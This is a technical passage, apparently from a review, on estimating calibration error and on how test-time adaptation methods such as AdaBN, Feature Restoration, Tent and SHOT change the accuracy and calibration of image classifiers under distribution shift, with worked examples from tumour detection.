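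Roelofs and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how many labelled examples it takes to tell a miscalibrated model from a calibrated one. Detecting an error of 2 points took more than 10,000 examples. With fewer than 500, only errors above 10 points were reliably detectable. Many differences between adaptation methods are smaller than 10 points, but comparing methods on the same images can be more precise than these figures suggest because the methods share much of the sampling error.

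Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, show that sampling biases a squared version of ECE by at most K/n, where K is the number of bins and n is the number of examples. For a calibrated two-class model whose predicted probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the bias is almost exactly K/(6n) once n is much larger than K. With 15 bins and 100 examples, the bias is 0.025, which corresponds to a typical gap of 16 percentage points. With 10,000 examples, the typical gap falls to 1.6 points.

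### Estimators that correct the bias

The debiased estimator, which Kumar and colleagues took from meteorology, subtracts an estimate of the sampling error from each bin's squared gap:

(conf_m − acc_m)² − acc_m(1 − acc_m) / (n_m − 1)

If eight of ten predictions at 90% confidence are correct, the squared gap is 0.01, and subtracting the correction of about 0.018 gives an estimate of −0.008. True calibration error can't be negative, but for a calibrated network the estimates average to zero over many samples. Kumar and colleagues prove that the number of labels this estimator needs grows with the square root of the number of bins, whereas the standard estimator needs a number proportional to the number of bins. Their proof covers squared error. For ordinary ECE, they offer a correction that worked well in experiments but has no guarantee.

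Roelofs and colleagues propose a different approach, the monotonic sweep, which starts with one equal-mass bin and adds bins for as long as accuracy keeps rising from each bin to the next. On simulated data with realistic miscalibration, it had less bias than the debiased estimator, but the debiased estimator was better for perfectly calibrated models. The choice of measure can change which recalibration method is selected. Roelofs and colleagues compared three recalibration methods on each of ten networks. Standard ECE gave the same best method as a more careful reference estimate for three networks, and the sweep did for seven.

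The sweep assumes that accuracy rises with confidence. Roelofs and colleagues set aside distribution shift when they justify this assumption, and it can fail on target data. In the earlier example of clear and difficult patches, the second hospital's predictions were 90% accurate at both 85% and 95% confidence. In a finite sample, the more confident half would be less accurate by chance about 50% of the time. The sweep would then stop at one bin, where mean confidence and accuracy are both about 90%, and give an error near zero instead of the true 5 points.

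Kernel estimates avoid bins by averaging over predictions with similar confidence, giving the nearest ones the most weight. They require choosing the width of the neighbourhood instead of the number of bins. The kernel method that Roelofs and colleagues tested had the least bias for perfectly calibrated models but by far the most for realistic ones.

Chatterjee and Barber's method has no such setting. They sort predictions by probability, subtract each probability from its outcome (1 or 0), multiply each difference by that of the next prediction, and average the products. Neighbours have almost the same probability, so if the model is miscalibrated there, both differences tend to have the same sign and their product is positive on average. If the model is calibrated, the differences are independent noise and the products average to zero. In expectation, the result never exceeds the true squared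 calibration error.

Berta and colleagues estimate ordinary ECE and squared versions of it. They use part of the labelled data to learn whether accuracy lies above or below confidence at each confidence level. On the remaining data, they average (outcome − confidence) where they expect underconfidence and (confidence − outcome) where they expect overconfidence. A wrong guess about the direction can only lower the expected result, so the method gives a lower bound on average. They tested it on 176 two-class models for tabular data, with simulated outcomes so that the true error was known. Most estimators that fit and score on the same data overestimated ECE in 69% to 98% of trials, compared with 13% to 34% for versions of the new method.

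On ordinary ECE, however, their default version was no more accurate than 15 equal-mass bins, within statistical error. Plain equal-mass binning with a large, fixed evaluation set therefore remains a reasonable choice for a two-class task such as tumour detection. The new method had a clearer advantage when they measured calibration over all classes at once.

No estimator works for every possible model. Chatterjee and Barber restate a proof that, for any estimator and any sample size, some distribution makes the expected estimate wrong by a fixed amount. If accuracy rose and fell sharply between neighbouring confidence values, we could not detect this from any finite sample. All of these methods assume that accuracy changes fairly smoothly with confidence.

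### Calibration of every class

The measures so far test only the probability of the predicted class. Class-wise calibration error compares the predicted probability of each class with how often that class occurs, and averages over the classes. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a system that assigns a patient a 50% chance of a benign tumour and a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer. The doctor needs the 10% to be right too, but top-label ECE doesn't measure whether it is.

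Class-wise error can also expose miscalibration in the predicted class that top-label ECE misses. The earlier tumour classifier with 90% confidence on every patch has a top-label ECE of zero, although only 80% of its "tumour" predictions are correct. Its class-wise error is 10 points because tumours make up 80% of the patches it gives a 90% tumour probability and none of those it gives 10%.

Class-wise ECE is not comparable with top-label ECE when there are many classes. The absolute errors in one image's predicted probabilities add up to at most 2, so with 100 classes, class-wise ECE cannot exceed 0.02, or 2 percentage points.

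Canonical calibration, the strictest standard, concerns the whole list of probabilities at once. Dong and colleagues define it by the condition

P(true class = k | s) = s_k for every class k,

where s is the list that the model gives. Measuring it with bins is rarely practical. If a model has ten classes and each probability falls into one of ten intervals, more than 90,000 combinations are possible, so almost every bin would be empty.

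The Brier score covers all classes without any bins, because it adds up the squared error of every class's probability, with the correct class coded as 1 and the others as 0. Roschewitz and colleagues recommend it as an alternative because ECE depends on the binning scheme and is sensitive to small test sets. With two classes, it is enough to score the probability f of one class. Sun and colleagues split the expected score into three parts:

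Brier = Var(Y) − Var(P(Y = 1 | f)) + E[(f − P(Y = 1 | f))²]

Var(Y) depends only on how common the classes are. The next term, called sharpness, is large when the predictions separate the classes well. The last term is the squared calibration error. A lower Brier score can therefore come from better separation, with no improvement in calibration.

### Why accuracy belongs beside ECE

The earlier coin-tossing predictor has zero calibration error but also zero sharpness, as does any predictor that always gives the class frequencies as its probabilities. The table compares the coin-tossing predictor with two useful predictors on patches, half of which are tumour.

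| Predictor | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% for each class | 50% | 0 | 0.250 |
| Right on 95% of patches, always 99.9% confident | 95% | 4.9 points | 0.050 |
| The same predictions with 95% confidence | 95% | 0 | 0.048 |

Neither ECE nor the Brier score can replace the other. ECE ranks the useless predictor equal to the best one. The Brier score separates them clearly, but it is barely affected by the overconfidence in the middle row. That overconfidence matters a lot to a hospital, which would expect one mistake in 1,000 patches and get 50.

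Distribution shift can make a low ECE misleading. If a network's predictions drifted towards the class frequencies, as Kang and colleagues often observed, and its accuracy also fell to chance, ECE would approach zero even though the network was no longer useful. Nado and colleagues likewise warn that a model can have a low ECE if it gives every class an equal probability and is right only as often as chance.

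The less accurate classifier can also have the lower ECE in less extreme cases. Eastwood and colleagues compared adaptation methods on corrupted photographs in 100 classes. AdaBN replaces the source means and variances in a network's batch-normalisation layers with those of the target. It had the lowest ECE of all the adapted networks, 12.5%, but its accuracy was 56.6%. Their own method, which retrains the network to restore its original features, had an ECE of 14.5% and an accuracy of 68.5%. A user who chose AdaBN for its lower ECE would misclassify about 12 more images in every 100.

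## What does realigning features with the source do to calibration?

AdaBN and the feature-restoring method of Eastwood and colleagues are both based on the idea that if a new stain has shifted a network's internal features, shifting them back should let the rest of the network work as it did on the source data. In practice, the effect on ECE depends on how much accuracy this restores.

### Batch normalisation, step by step

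A batch-normalisation layer rescales each channel of a network, a channel being the set of values that one filter produces across an image. For a value x, the layer computes

x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

where μ and σ² are the channel's mean and variance, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The layer then multiplies x̂ by one learned number and adds another.

During training, the layer computes μ and σ² for each batch, over every position in every image of the batch. It also keeps a running average of both. After training, developers normally freeze these averages, and the network uses them for all later images.

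The frozen values suit only images like the source images. Suppose a channel has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 at the first hospital, and the second hospital's stain doubles every value in it. A patch that would have produced 5 now produces 10. Ignoring ε, the stored statistics turn this into (10 − 1) / 2 = 4.5 instead of the correct (5 − 1) / 2 = 2. Using the second hospital's own mean of 2 and standard deviation of 4 gives (10 − 2) / 4 = 2, the same as before the shift.

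AdaBN computes these new statistics from all the target images, while prediction-time batch normalisation, which Nado and colleagues tested, uses only the batch being classified. Neither method needs labels or changes the learned weights. The prediction-time version makes each prediction depend on the other images in its batch, but Nado and colleagues found only slightly worse results when they computed the statistics from one batch of each corruption and reused them for the rest of that corruption's images.

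A small batch gives unreliable statistics. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, therefore blend them with the stored ones:

μ = N/(N + n) × μ_source + n/(N + n) × μ_target

The variance follows the same rule. The number of target images is n, and N is a chosen number that sets how much the source statistics count. With n = 8 and N = 16, the target statistics get one third of the weight. The unblended version is still a standard baseline. For example, *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) uses it as the baseline that needs no gradient steps.

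### A temperature without labels

Nado and colleagues point out that the denominator of batch normalisation acts like an adjustable temperature. The effect is clearest when the normalisation layer comes directly before the last layer. Each logit is then a weighted sum of the normalised features plus a constant. If a shift multiplies the standard deviation of every channel by s without changing the means, replacing the stored standard deviations with those of the batch divides each weighted sum by s. Apart from the constants, this is temperature scaling with T = s. In the earlier example, a stain that doubled every feature raised confidence from 95% to 99.7%, and using the batch's statistics would bring it back to 95%. Ordinary temperature scaling needs labels to find T, whereas batch normalisation recalculates it for each batch from the spread of the unlabelled features.

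In a real network, each channel has its own factor and most normalisation layers lie deeper inside, so the predicted class can change too. More seriously, the spread of the features does not measure how often the network is wrong. Suppose blur halves every feature and confidence falls from 95% to 81%. Recomputing the normalisation statistics would restore the 95%. That confidence is correct if the blur has only scaled the features, but too high if it has also removed the details that distinguish tumour from healthy tissue.

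Nado and colleagues also tested the idea by raising ε, which makes the denominator larger and so lowers confidence. They found that they could raise it to about a hundred times its default before accuracy collapsed, and that this noticeably improved the calibration of single networks. It did not help ensembles, whose averaged predictions are already less extreme.

The other experiment suggests that temperature is only part of the explanation. Updating only the last normalisation layer, while keeping the source statistics everywhere else, made the network do worse than no update at all. Changing the temperature near the output could not make up for the misaligned features in earlier layers.

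### Results on corrupted photographs

Nado and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, the corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For single networks, prediction-time statistics improved both accuracy and calibration under shift, and did better than a temperature fitted on source labels. On ImageNet-C, calibration improved because the network became slightly less confident and its predictions at a given confidence were more often correct.

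*Test-Time Model Adaptation with Only Forward Passes* (Niu, Miao and colleagues, 2024) reports results for one of the hardest cases, ImageNet photographs with the strongest Gaussian noise. A 50-layer network using its stored statistics had an accuracy of 3.0% and an ECE of 19.7%. With statistics from the target data, its accuracy was 16.0% and its ECE was 1.3%. The adapted network's mean confidence was therefore between 14.7% and 17.3%, which is appropriately low for a network that was still wrong on 84% of images.

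Ensembles were an exception. On ImageNet-C, an ensemble with prediction-time statistics had the best accuracy and Brier score, but its ECE was worse than with the stored statistics. Nado and colleagues suspect that their choice of 30 bins caused this. Another possible explanation is that the ensemble, which was less confident to begin with, became underconfident.

### Where new statistics do harm

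The method helps less when there is no systematic shift to correct. On ImageNet-V2, a second test set collected much as ImageNet's was, prediction-time statistics lowered a single network's ECE from 8.5% to 6.5%, but accuracy also fell, from 62.0% to 58.3%, and the Brier score got worse. If the network was overconfident in every bin, mean confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, so it fell from 70.5% to 64.8%, and ECE improved because this drop was larger than the drop in accuracy. Nado and colleagues saw the same pattern on ordinary ImageNet test images, where the lower ECE cannot come from correcting a shift.

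The effect is larger on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because networks misclassify them. ECE fell from 40.7% to 29.0%, while accuracy stayed below 2%. When nearly every prediction is wrong, ECE is close to mean confidence, so the network became roughly 12 points less confident but remained too inaccurate to be useful.

New statistics can also replace better ones. Nado and colleagues tested a network whose training had included 300 million additional images, and prediction-time statistics made it worse on ImageNet-C. They suggest that the large collection already contained many images resembling the corrupted ones, so its stored statistics were more informative than those of a small target batch. Later results on accuracy agree:

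- Schneider and colleagues measured the mean corruption error, which expresses a network's error rate as a percentage of that of AlexNet, an older network. New statistics cut it from 66.6% to 56.7% for a network trained on ImageNet alone. For the same design pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, it barely moved, from 51.7% to 51.6%, and for a larger version it rose from 45.7% to 47.3%.
- *A Lost Opportunity for Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested CLIP, a model pretrained on images paired with text. Recomputing the statistics raised the average error rate of its 50-layer version from 50.2% to 74.1%.

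The target images must also share the same kind of shift. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the corruptions of ImageNet-C together, new statistics reduced a network's error rate only from 61.1% to 60.9%. Statistics averaged over blurred, noisy and foggy images describe none of them well. When Nado and colleagues mixed up to 19 corruptions, new statistics still gave better calibration than stored ones, so they may improve calibration even where they barely improve accuracy. A hospital that receives slides from several laboratories would do better to compute separate statistics for each laboratory.

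### Networks without batch normalisation

Many newer networks, including vision transformers, use layer or group normalisation. These methods compute a mean and variance for each image and store no statistics from training, so AdaBN has nothing to replace. Shift still affects these networks. Schneider and colleagues found that a 50-layer network with group normalisation had a mean corruption error of 72.4% on ImageNet-C. The version with batch normalisation had an error of 76.7% with its stored statistics and 62.2% with new ones. They conclude that the shift is still present in networks without batch normalisation, but is harder to fix because the learned weights absorb it.

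One remedy is to record source statistics separately and align the target features with them. Mehrbod, Vianna and colleagues (2025), in *Test Time Adaptation Using Adaptive Quantile Recalibration*, store 101 percentiles of each channel and map each target percentile onto the source percentile of the same rank. This can in principle undo any distortion that keeps the values in the same order, such as one that squeezes high values together, whereas matching the mean and variance can undo only a shift and a stretch. On ImageNet-C at medium intensity, their method raised accuracy from 60.0% to 63.8% for a vision transformer. For a network with batch normalisation, accuracy was 41.6% without adaptation, 53.1% with new means and variances, and 54.4% with percentiles. *Robustifying Vision Transformer without Retraining from Scratch by Test-Time Class-Conditional Feature Alignment* (2022) also uses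 stored source statistics but aligns features class by class.

Niu and colleagues measured calibration, which cannot be inferred from better accuracy. They leave the weights of a vision transformer unchanged and add three adjustable vectors to its input. They then search for vectors that bring the means and standard deviations of internal features close to their source values. The search can also favour vectors that make predictions more confident. The table shows the average over 15 corruptions at the strongest intensity.

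| What the search optimised | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 55.5% | 10.5% |
| Feature alignment only | 63.4% | 9.4% |
| Confidence only | 44.9% | 36.8% |
| Both | 65.4% | 3.3% |

Alignment alone raised accuracy by 8 points but lowered ECE by only 1 point. A simpler method, which adds the difference between the source and target means to the last layer's features, raised accuracy to 59.1% but worsened ECE to 12.7%.

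The last row of the table is surprising, because optimising confidence alone gave very poor results. Accuracy rose by only 2 points between the second row and the last, which is too little to explain a fall of 6 points in ECE. The most likely explanation is that alignment left the transformer underconfident, and some extra confidence corrected this. If so, the benefit would not carry over to a network that is overconfident after alignment.

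### Feature Restoration

Eastwood and colleagues restrict their method to what they call measurement shift. They treat an image as a measurement process m applied to a scene L, such as a piece of tissue, so the source image is m_s(L) and the target image is m_t(L). A shift counts as a measurement shift if restoring the source features is enough to restore performance, as may be the case with a new scanner, stain or camera. This is close to the acquisition shift of Castro and colleagues, but adds the requirement that the source features still suffice.

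Their method, Feature Restoration, splits the network into a feature extractor g and a final classifier h, which turns features into class probabilities. The aim is to find a new extractor for which

g_t(m_t(L)) = g_s(m_s(L))

so that the same tissue produces the same features at both hospitals.

Before deployment, the developers pass the source images through the network and store an eight-bin histogram of each feature and each logit. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, the histograms take up 0.02 megabytes in total, compared with 49 for the network and 150 for the images. Histograms record more than a mean and variance can. On CIFAR-10, the histograms of many features had two peaks, which Eastwood and colleagues interpret as "detected" and "not detected". Under one type of noise, the two peaks merged into one with a similar mean, so adjusting the mean could not undo the change.

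The histograms are "soft", meaning that a value close to the edge of a bin counts partly towards the neighbouring bin, so the counts change smoothly as the features change. Ordinary counts usually stay the same when a feature changes slightly, which would give gradient descent no direction to follow.

At the target, training adjusts the extractor to reduce the difference between the stored histograms and those of each batch of target images. For a source histogram p and a target histogram q, the difference is the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence:

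D(p, q) = ½ Σ_b p_b log(p_b / q_b) + ½ Σ_b q_b log(q_b / p_b)

D is zero when the source and target histograms are identical. If a feature falls equally often into two bins in the source data but 90% and 10% of the time in the target data, the two halves of D are 0.26 and 0.18, for a total of 0.44. The loss is the sum of D over all features and logits. On CIFAR-100-C, the corrupted version of CIFAR-100, leaving the logits out of the loss reduced accuracy from 65.5% to 62.3%.

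The classifier h stays frozen throughout, so a given set of features always leads to the same probabilities as on the source. If h could change, the network might reach the right histograms with features whose meaning is different.

Bottom-Up Feature Restoration (BUFR) uses the same loss but trains the extractor in stages. It first updates only the block of layers nearest the image, for 30 passes through the data, then adds the next block, and so on. A change in brightness or blur mainly affects how the first layers detect edges and colours. Once those layers are corrected, later layers receive inputs similar to those from the source data and need little change. On one set of altered characters, updating the first layer alone brought the features of all later layers close to their source distributions. Ordinary Feature Restoration changed every layer by a similar amount, which can destroy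 useful structure in the later ones.

### An offset, a rotation and a different mix of classes

Eastwood and colleagues give a simple case in which realigning features with the source works. The label is −1 or +1, and the input is a number drawn uniformly from within 0.5 of the label. The best classifier uses only the input's sign. If the target instrument adds 2 to every input, all inputs become positive and the classifier always predicts +1. Restoring the source distribution subtracts the 2, and every prediction is correct again.

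This works because both classes are as common in the target as in the source. Suppose the source classes are balanced but 90% of target labels are +1. The target mean is then 2.8, and a method that restores the source mean of 0 subtracts 2.8 rather than 2. The inputs of class +1 now lie between −0.3 and 0.7, so the classifier gets 30% of them wrong. Matching the source histogram has the same problem, because half of the source inputs are negative but only 10% of the target inputs should be. Eastwood and colleagues saw the effect on VisDA-C, where a network trained on synthetic images must classify real ones and the class frequencies differ. Feature Restoration reached an average accuracy of 73.7%, which rose to 82.8% when they balanced the classes.

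The method fails in their second case. The scene is several numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution that is the same in every direction, and the label is the first number. The target instrument rotates the scene. Each feature keeps its old distribution, so the loss is already zero and adaptation changes nothing. If the task is to predict the sign of the first number and the rotation is 90 degrees, the classifier uses an unrelated number and is right half the time, with the same confidence as before.

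Eastwood and colleagues use this case to show that matching features one at a time may not be enough. The rotation also leaves the joint distribution of all the features unchanged, so no method could detect it from unlabelled images.

Matching single features guarantees that their joint distribution matches only if the features are independent. Suppose half of the source patches are tumour, with two features both equal to 1, and half are healthy, with both equal to 0. On the target, each feature is still 1 half of the time, but independently of the other. Both histograms match perfectly, although half of the target patches have a combination that never occurred in training. The stored logit histograms can help detect this. If a logit is the sum of the two features, it was always 0 or 2 on the source but equals 1 for half of the target patches, so the loss is no longer zero. But with hundreds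 of features and only a few logits, many mismatches can remain.

### How the comparison was run

Much of the published evidence on adaptation and ECE comes from experiments by Eastwood and colleagues. They train a five-layer network for digits and characters and an 18-layer one for photographs and tissue slides. For CIFAR, they adapt a network trained on the clean training images to corrupted versions of the test images. They repeat each experiment with five random seeds and compute ECE with ten bins of equal width. The methods that train the network, except BUFR, make 150 passes through the target data.

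They choose each method's learning rate from five values between 0.0001 and 1, using labelled validation images from the target. This is common practice, but, as they acknowledge, a hospital without target labels could not do it. Their results therefore show what each method achieves with a well-chosen learning rate, and results with a poorly chosen one could be much worse. This tuning also favours the trained methods over AdaBN, which has no learning rate to choose.

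### Do restored features bring calibration back?

Perfectly restoring the source features would preserve calibration if the mix of tissue and labels stayed the same. Each piece of tissue would produce the same features at both hospitals, so the frozen classifier would give it the same probabilities. Predictions at each confidence level would then be correct as often as at the source hospital, and ECE would equal its source value. On corrupted photographs, however, the methods of Eastwood and colleagues recovered much of the accuracy but less of the calibration.

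| Network | CIFAR-10-C accuracy | CIFAR-10-C ECE | CIFAR-100-C accuracy | CIFAR-100-C ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted, clean images | 95.3% | 2.4% | 76.4% | 4.8% |
| Unadapted | 57.8% | 28.2% | 36.4% | 19.4% |
| AdaBN | 80.4% | 11.2% | 56.6% | 12.5% |
| Feature Restoration | 87.2% | 11.3% | 65.5% | 15.7% |
| BUFR | 89.4% | 10.0% | 68.5% | 14.5% |

BUFR cut the error rate on CIFAR-10-C almost in half compared with AdaBN, but its ECE was only 1.2 points lower. Mean confidence helps to explain this. If nearly all bins were overconfident, mean confidence was about 99% for BUFR and 92% for AdaBN, compared with 98% on clean images. BUFR aligns the logits as well as the features, so it tends to restore the original level of confidence, but accuracy was still 5.9 points lower than on clean images. Adding this loss to the original ECE of 2.4% gives 8.3%, not far from the measured 10.0%. The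 same sum for CIFAR-100-C gives 12.7%, compared with a measured 14.5%. AdaBN restored less accuracy but also left confidence lower, so its ECE was close to BUFR's.

BUFR did best where the corruption had changed the shape of the features. Impulse noise replaces scattered pixels, and it merged the two peaks described above. Under this noise, BUFR had an accuracy of 89.3% and an ECE of 10.2% on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 62.1% and 23.3% for AdaBN.

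AdaBN also made calibration worse in some cases, which the averages hide. On CIFAR-100-C, it raised ECE for six of the 19 corruptions, even though it improved accuracy on all six. With snow, for example, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 53.5% while ECE rose from 8.5% to 14.4%. The unadapted network's ECE was below 9% on these six corruptions and above 10% on the other 13, where AdaBN lowered it. New statistics are therefore more likely to worsen calibration at a hospital whose network is still fairly well calibrated than at one whose network is badly calibrated.

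Eastwood and colleagues directly tested the link between restoration and calibration on corrupted characters, using a clean and an altered version of each image. They measured how far each adapted network's features for the altered version were from the original network's features for the clean one. Across nine networks, this distance had a rank correlation of 0.6 with ECE, so networks with better-restored features tended to be better calibrated.

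With only nine networks, a rank correlation at least this strong in either direction would arise by chance about 9% of the time. However, the pattern is much clearer without the three networks trained to make confident predictions. The other six rank in the same order by distance as by ECE, from BUFR (best) to the unadapted network (worst). They also rank in the same order by accuracy, so this comparison cannot separate the benefit of restored features from the benefit of fewer mistakes.

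The three excluded networks weaken the overall correlation because two of them had better-restored features but worse calibration. Training on pseudo-labels brought the features closer to their original values than AdaBN did, with an average distance of 2.6 compared with 3.1, and gave higher accuracy, but its ECE was 49.9%, compared with 30.3% for AdaBN.

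## Why does training on a model's own confident predictions raise calibration error?

On corrupted characters, training on pseudo-labels improved accuracy but made calibration much worse. The pseudo-label loss falls as the model's confidence rises, whether or not accuracy improves. The same is true of entropy minimisation, which Tent and SHOT, a source-free method, both use.

These methods can raise accuracy because confident predictions are usually correct more often. On CIFAR-100-C, Wang and colleagues found that predictions with lower entropy had lower error rates. But this shows only that confidence ranks predictions well. A network that is right on 80% of the images it classifies with 99% confidence, and on 50% of those it classifies with 90% confidence, ranks them correctly but is overconfident at both levels.

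### Pseudo-labels, Tent and SHOT

Pseudo-labelling takes the predicted class ŷ as the label and applies the usual classification loss:

L = −log p_ŷ

The loss approaches zero as confidence approaches 100%. Some versions use only predictions above a confidence threshold.

Tent instead minimises the entropy of the whole list of class probabilities:

H = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability. It is largest when all K classes are equally likely, where it equals log K, or 0.69 nats for two classes.

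For each batch of target images, Tent recomputes the normalisation statistics, makes its predictions and averages their entropy. It then adjusts the learned scale γ and shift β of each normalisation channel to lower this average, and uses the new values from the next batch onwards. These scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. Wang and colleagues keep the other parameters fixed because the weights are Tent's only information about the source data, and changing them freely could undo the original training.

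With a single image, the network could reach zero entropy by giving all the probability to the class that was already most probable. Wang and colleagues try to prevent this by averaging entropy over a batch, so that one change to γ and β has to suit many images. However, the average entropy is also zero if the network assigns every image to the same class with full confidence.

Liang, Hu and Feng (2020), in *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?*, designed SHOT to avoid that outcome. They freeze the last layer and train the feature extractor to minimise

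L = average H + Σ_k p̄_k log p̄_k

where p̄_k is the average probability of class k over the target images. The second term, called the diversity term, is lowest when the network predicts all classes equally often. With two classes, it is −0.69 for an even split and 0 if every image goes to one class. The version with only these two terms is called SHOT-IM.

The full method adds pseudo-labels based on clusters. It computes an average feature vector for each class, weighted by the predicted probabilities, and labels each image with the class whose average is nearest. It then recomputes the averages and labels once more. Liang and colleagues give the example of an image from the second of five classes, with predicted probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Entropy minimisation may push the probability of the first class to 100%. A cluster label may correct the class, but the loss still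 pushes confidence in the corrected class towards 100%.

None of these losses compares a prediction with the true label. Suppose half of a hospital's patches are tumour, and a network labels half of all patches "tumour" by a rule unrelated to the tissue, always with 100% confidence. Both terms of SHOT-IM are then at their lowest possible values, although accuracy and ECE are both 50%.

### A larger margin with the same prediction

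With two classes, confidence depends only on the margin m, the gap between the two logits:

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−m))

| Margin | Confidence | Entropy, nats | Pseudo-label loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The predicted class is the same in every row. Suppose a network gives 1,000 patches a margin of 1, which means 73% confidence, and classifies 730 of them correctly. It is well calibrated. If training raises every margin to 4, both losses fall by more than 80%. The network still classifies 730 patches correctly, but its confidence on all 1,000 is now 98%, so its ECE is 25 percentage points.

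Multiplying every margin by four is equivalent to temperature scaling with T = 1/4, whereas correcting overconfidence requires T above 1. Tent can easily make such a change. If a normalisation layer comes directly before the last layer, multiplying its scale γ and shift β by four multiplies every logit by four, apart from the last layer's bias terms.

Without a confidence threshold, pseudo-labelling gives more weight to uncertain predictions than entropy minimisation does. As the margin m grows, the pseudo-label loss falls at the rate 1 − p, where p is the confidence, and the entropy falls at the rate m p (1 − p). The pseudo-label rate is highest at 50% confidence, where the pseudo-label is least trustworthy, while the entropy rate is zero there and peaks at about 82%.

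In *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured the rise in confidence separately from any change in accuracy. They applied four adaptation methods to CLIP, a model pretrained on images paired with text, and tested it on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs. Between 61% and 90% of images kept their original predicted class, depending on the method. Accuracy on those images could not change, but mean confidence rose by 9 to 30 points and ECE by 9 to 20 points.

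Accuracy can still improve on other images because the network uses the same parameters for every image. If most confident predictions are right, a change that raises their margins may also move less certain images of the same class to the correct side of the boundary. Eastwood and colleagues point out that this requires the target images to form reasonably separate clusters in the network's features, each mostly of one class. If the shift has mixed the classes together, training can tighten the clusters without separating the classes.

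### Why CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C give different answers

Eastwood and colleagues compared these methods on the two sets of corrupted photographs. The last column for each set is accuracy plus ECE, which is an upper bound on mean confidence.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C accuracy | ECE | Sum | CIFAR-100-C accuracy | ECE | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 57.8% | 28.2% | 86.0% | 36.4% | 19.4% | 55.8% |
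| AdaBN | 80.4% | 11.2% | 91.6% | 56.6% | 12.5% | 69.1% |
| Pseudo-labels | 82.5% | 17.5% | 100.0% | 62.1% | 37.7% | 99.8% |
| SHOT-IM | 85.4% | 14.6% | 100.0% | 67.0% | 32.9% | 99.9% |
| Tent | 86.6% | 12.8% | 99.4% | 66.0% | 25.7% | 91.7% |

On CIFAR-100-C, Tent raised accuracy by almost 30 points but also raised ECE from 19.4% to 25.7%. Pseudo-labelling nearly doubled ECE. On CIFAR-10-C, all three confidence-raising methods gave a much lower ECE than the unadapted network.

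The difference comes mainly from accuracy. For pseudo-labels and SHOT-IM, ECE is within 0.2 points of the error rate on both sets, as one would expect if confidence is close to 100% on nearly every image. A network this confident ends up with a lower ECE than it started with only if its final error rate is below its original ECE. On CIFAR-10-C, pseudo-labelling left an error rate of 17.5%, below the original ECE of 28.2%. On CIFAR-100-C, it left an error rate of 37.9%, above the original ECE of 19.4%. A fully confident network would need an accuracy above 80.6% to bring ECE below that, and the same kind of network reached only 76.4% on clean images.

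Comparing Tent with the unadapted network also understates how much entropy minimisation raises calibration error. Tent replaces the source statistics as AdaBN does, so AdaBN is equivalent to Tent without entropy minimisation. Tent's ECE was 1.6 points higher than AdaBN's on CIFAR-10-C and 13.2 points higher on CIFAR-100-C. Tent was also more accurate, by 6.2 and 9.4 points, but its confidence rose by more than its accuracy.

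Even on CIFAR-10-C, Tent had a higher ECE than the unadapted network for four of the 19 corruptions, all among the milder ones: changes in brightness, changes in colour saturation, elastic distortion and JPEG compression. For brightness changes, for example, Tent raised accuracy from 91.4% to 93.2% but also raised ECE from 4.7% to 6.4%. If a hospital's network has lost little accuracy, Tent therefore has little accuracy to restore and may make calibration worse.

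### Confidence keeps rising after accuracy levels off

The results in the table come from 150 passes through the target images. Eastwood and colleagues also tested a single pass, scoring each batch as it arrived. On CIFAR-100-C, Tent had an accuracy of 63.1% and an ECE of 14.3% with a single pass. With 150 passes, its accuracy was 2.9 points higher and its ECE was 11.4 points higher. For SHOT-IM, the increases were 4.7 points in accuracy and 19.1 points in ECE. The two experiments used separately chosen learning rates, so the number of passes may not explain the whole difference.

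Zhou and Levine (2021), in *Training on Test Data with Bayesian Adaptation for Covariate Shift*, saw the same pattern over fewer passes. On CIFAR-100-C at the strongest corruption level, a network with new normalisation statistics had an accuracy of 57.6% and an ECE of 23.8%. One pass of Tent improved both, to 62.5% and 22.8%. After five passes, accuracy was only one point higher than after one pass, but ECE had risen to 25.9%. Stopping early is therefore a precaution that gives up little accuracy, although a hospital without labels cannot tell when accuracy has stopped improving.

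Calibration can also deteriorate within one pass. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) ran Tent on a stream of CIFAR-10 images, all corrupted with Gaussian noise. Calibration error rose steadily along the stream, and the final model's error was about three times the initial model's. The type of corruption never changed, so a new shift cannot explain the increase.

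A second experiment kept the network fixed while a stream of images went through 15 types of corruption. ECE was about 20% for both the first and the last 1,000 images, but the reliability diagrams differed so much that one temperature would not have suited both groups. If Tent were running on such a stream, a temperature fitted at the start would go out of date because both the network and the images would change.

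### When extra confidence improves calibration

Entropy minimisation does not always raise ECE. Zhou and Levine found that ECE on ImageNet-C was 17.1% with new normalisation statistics alone and 3.4% after one pass of Tent. The table shows their results for single networks and for ensembles of ten. The CIFAR-100-C results are for the strongest corruptions, and those for ImageNet-C are averages over all strengths. The last row is their own method, Bayesian Adaptation for Covariate Shift (BACS).

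| Method | CIFAR-100-C accuracy | CIFAR-100-C ECE | ImageNet-C accuracy | ImageNet-C ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New statistics, one network | 57.6% | 23.8% | 51.5% | 17.1% |
| Tent, one network | 62.5% | 22.8% | 57.1% | 3.4% |
| New statistics, ten networks | 64.2% | 5.2% | 58.3% | 25.9% |
| Tent, ten networks | 67.8% | 5.9% | 62.4% | 10.1% |
| BACS, ten networks | 68.3% | 6.5% | 63.0% | 8.3% |

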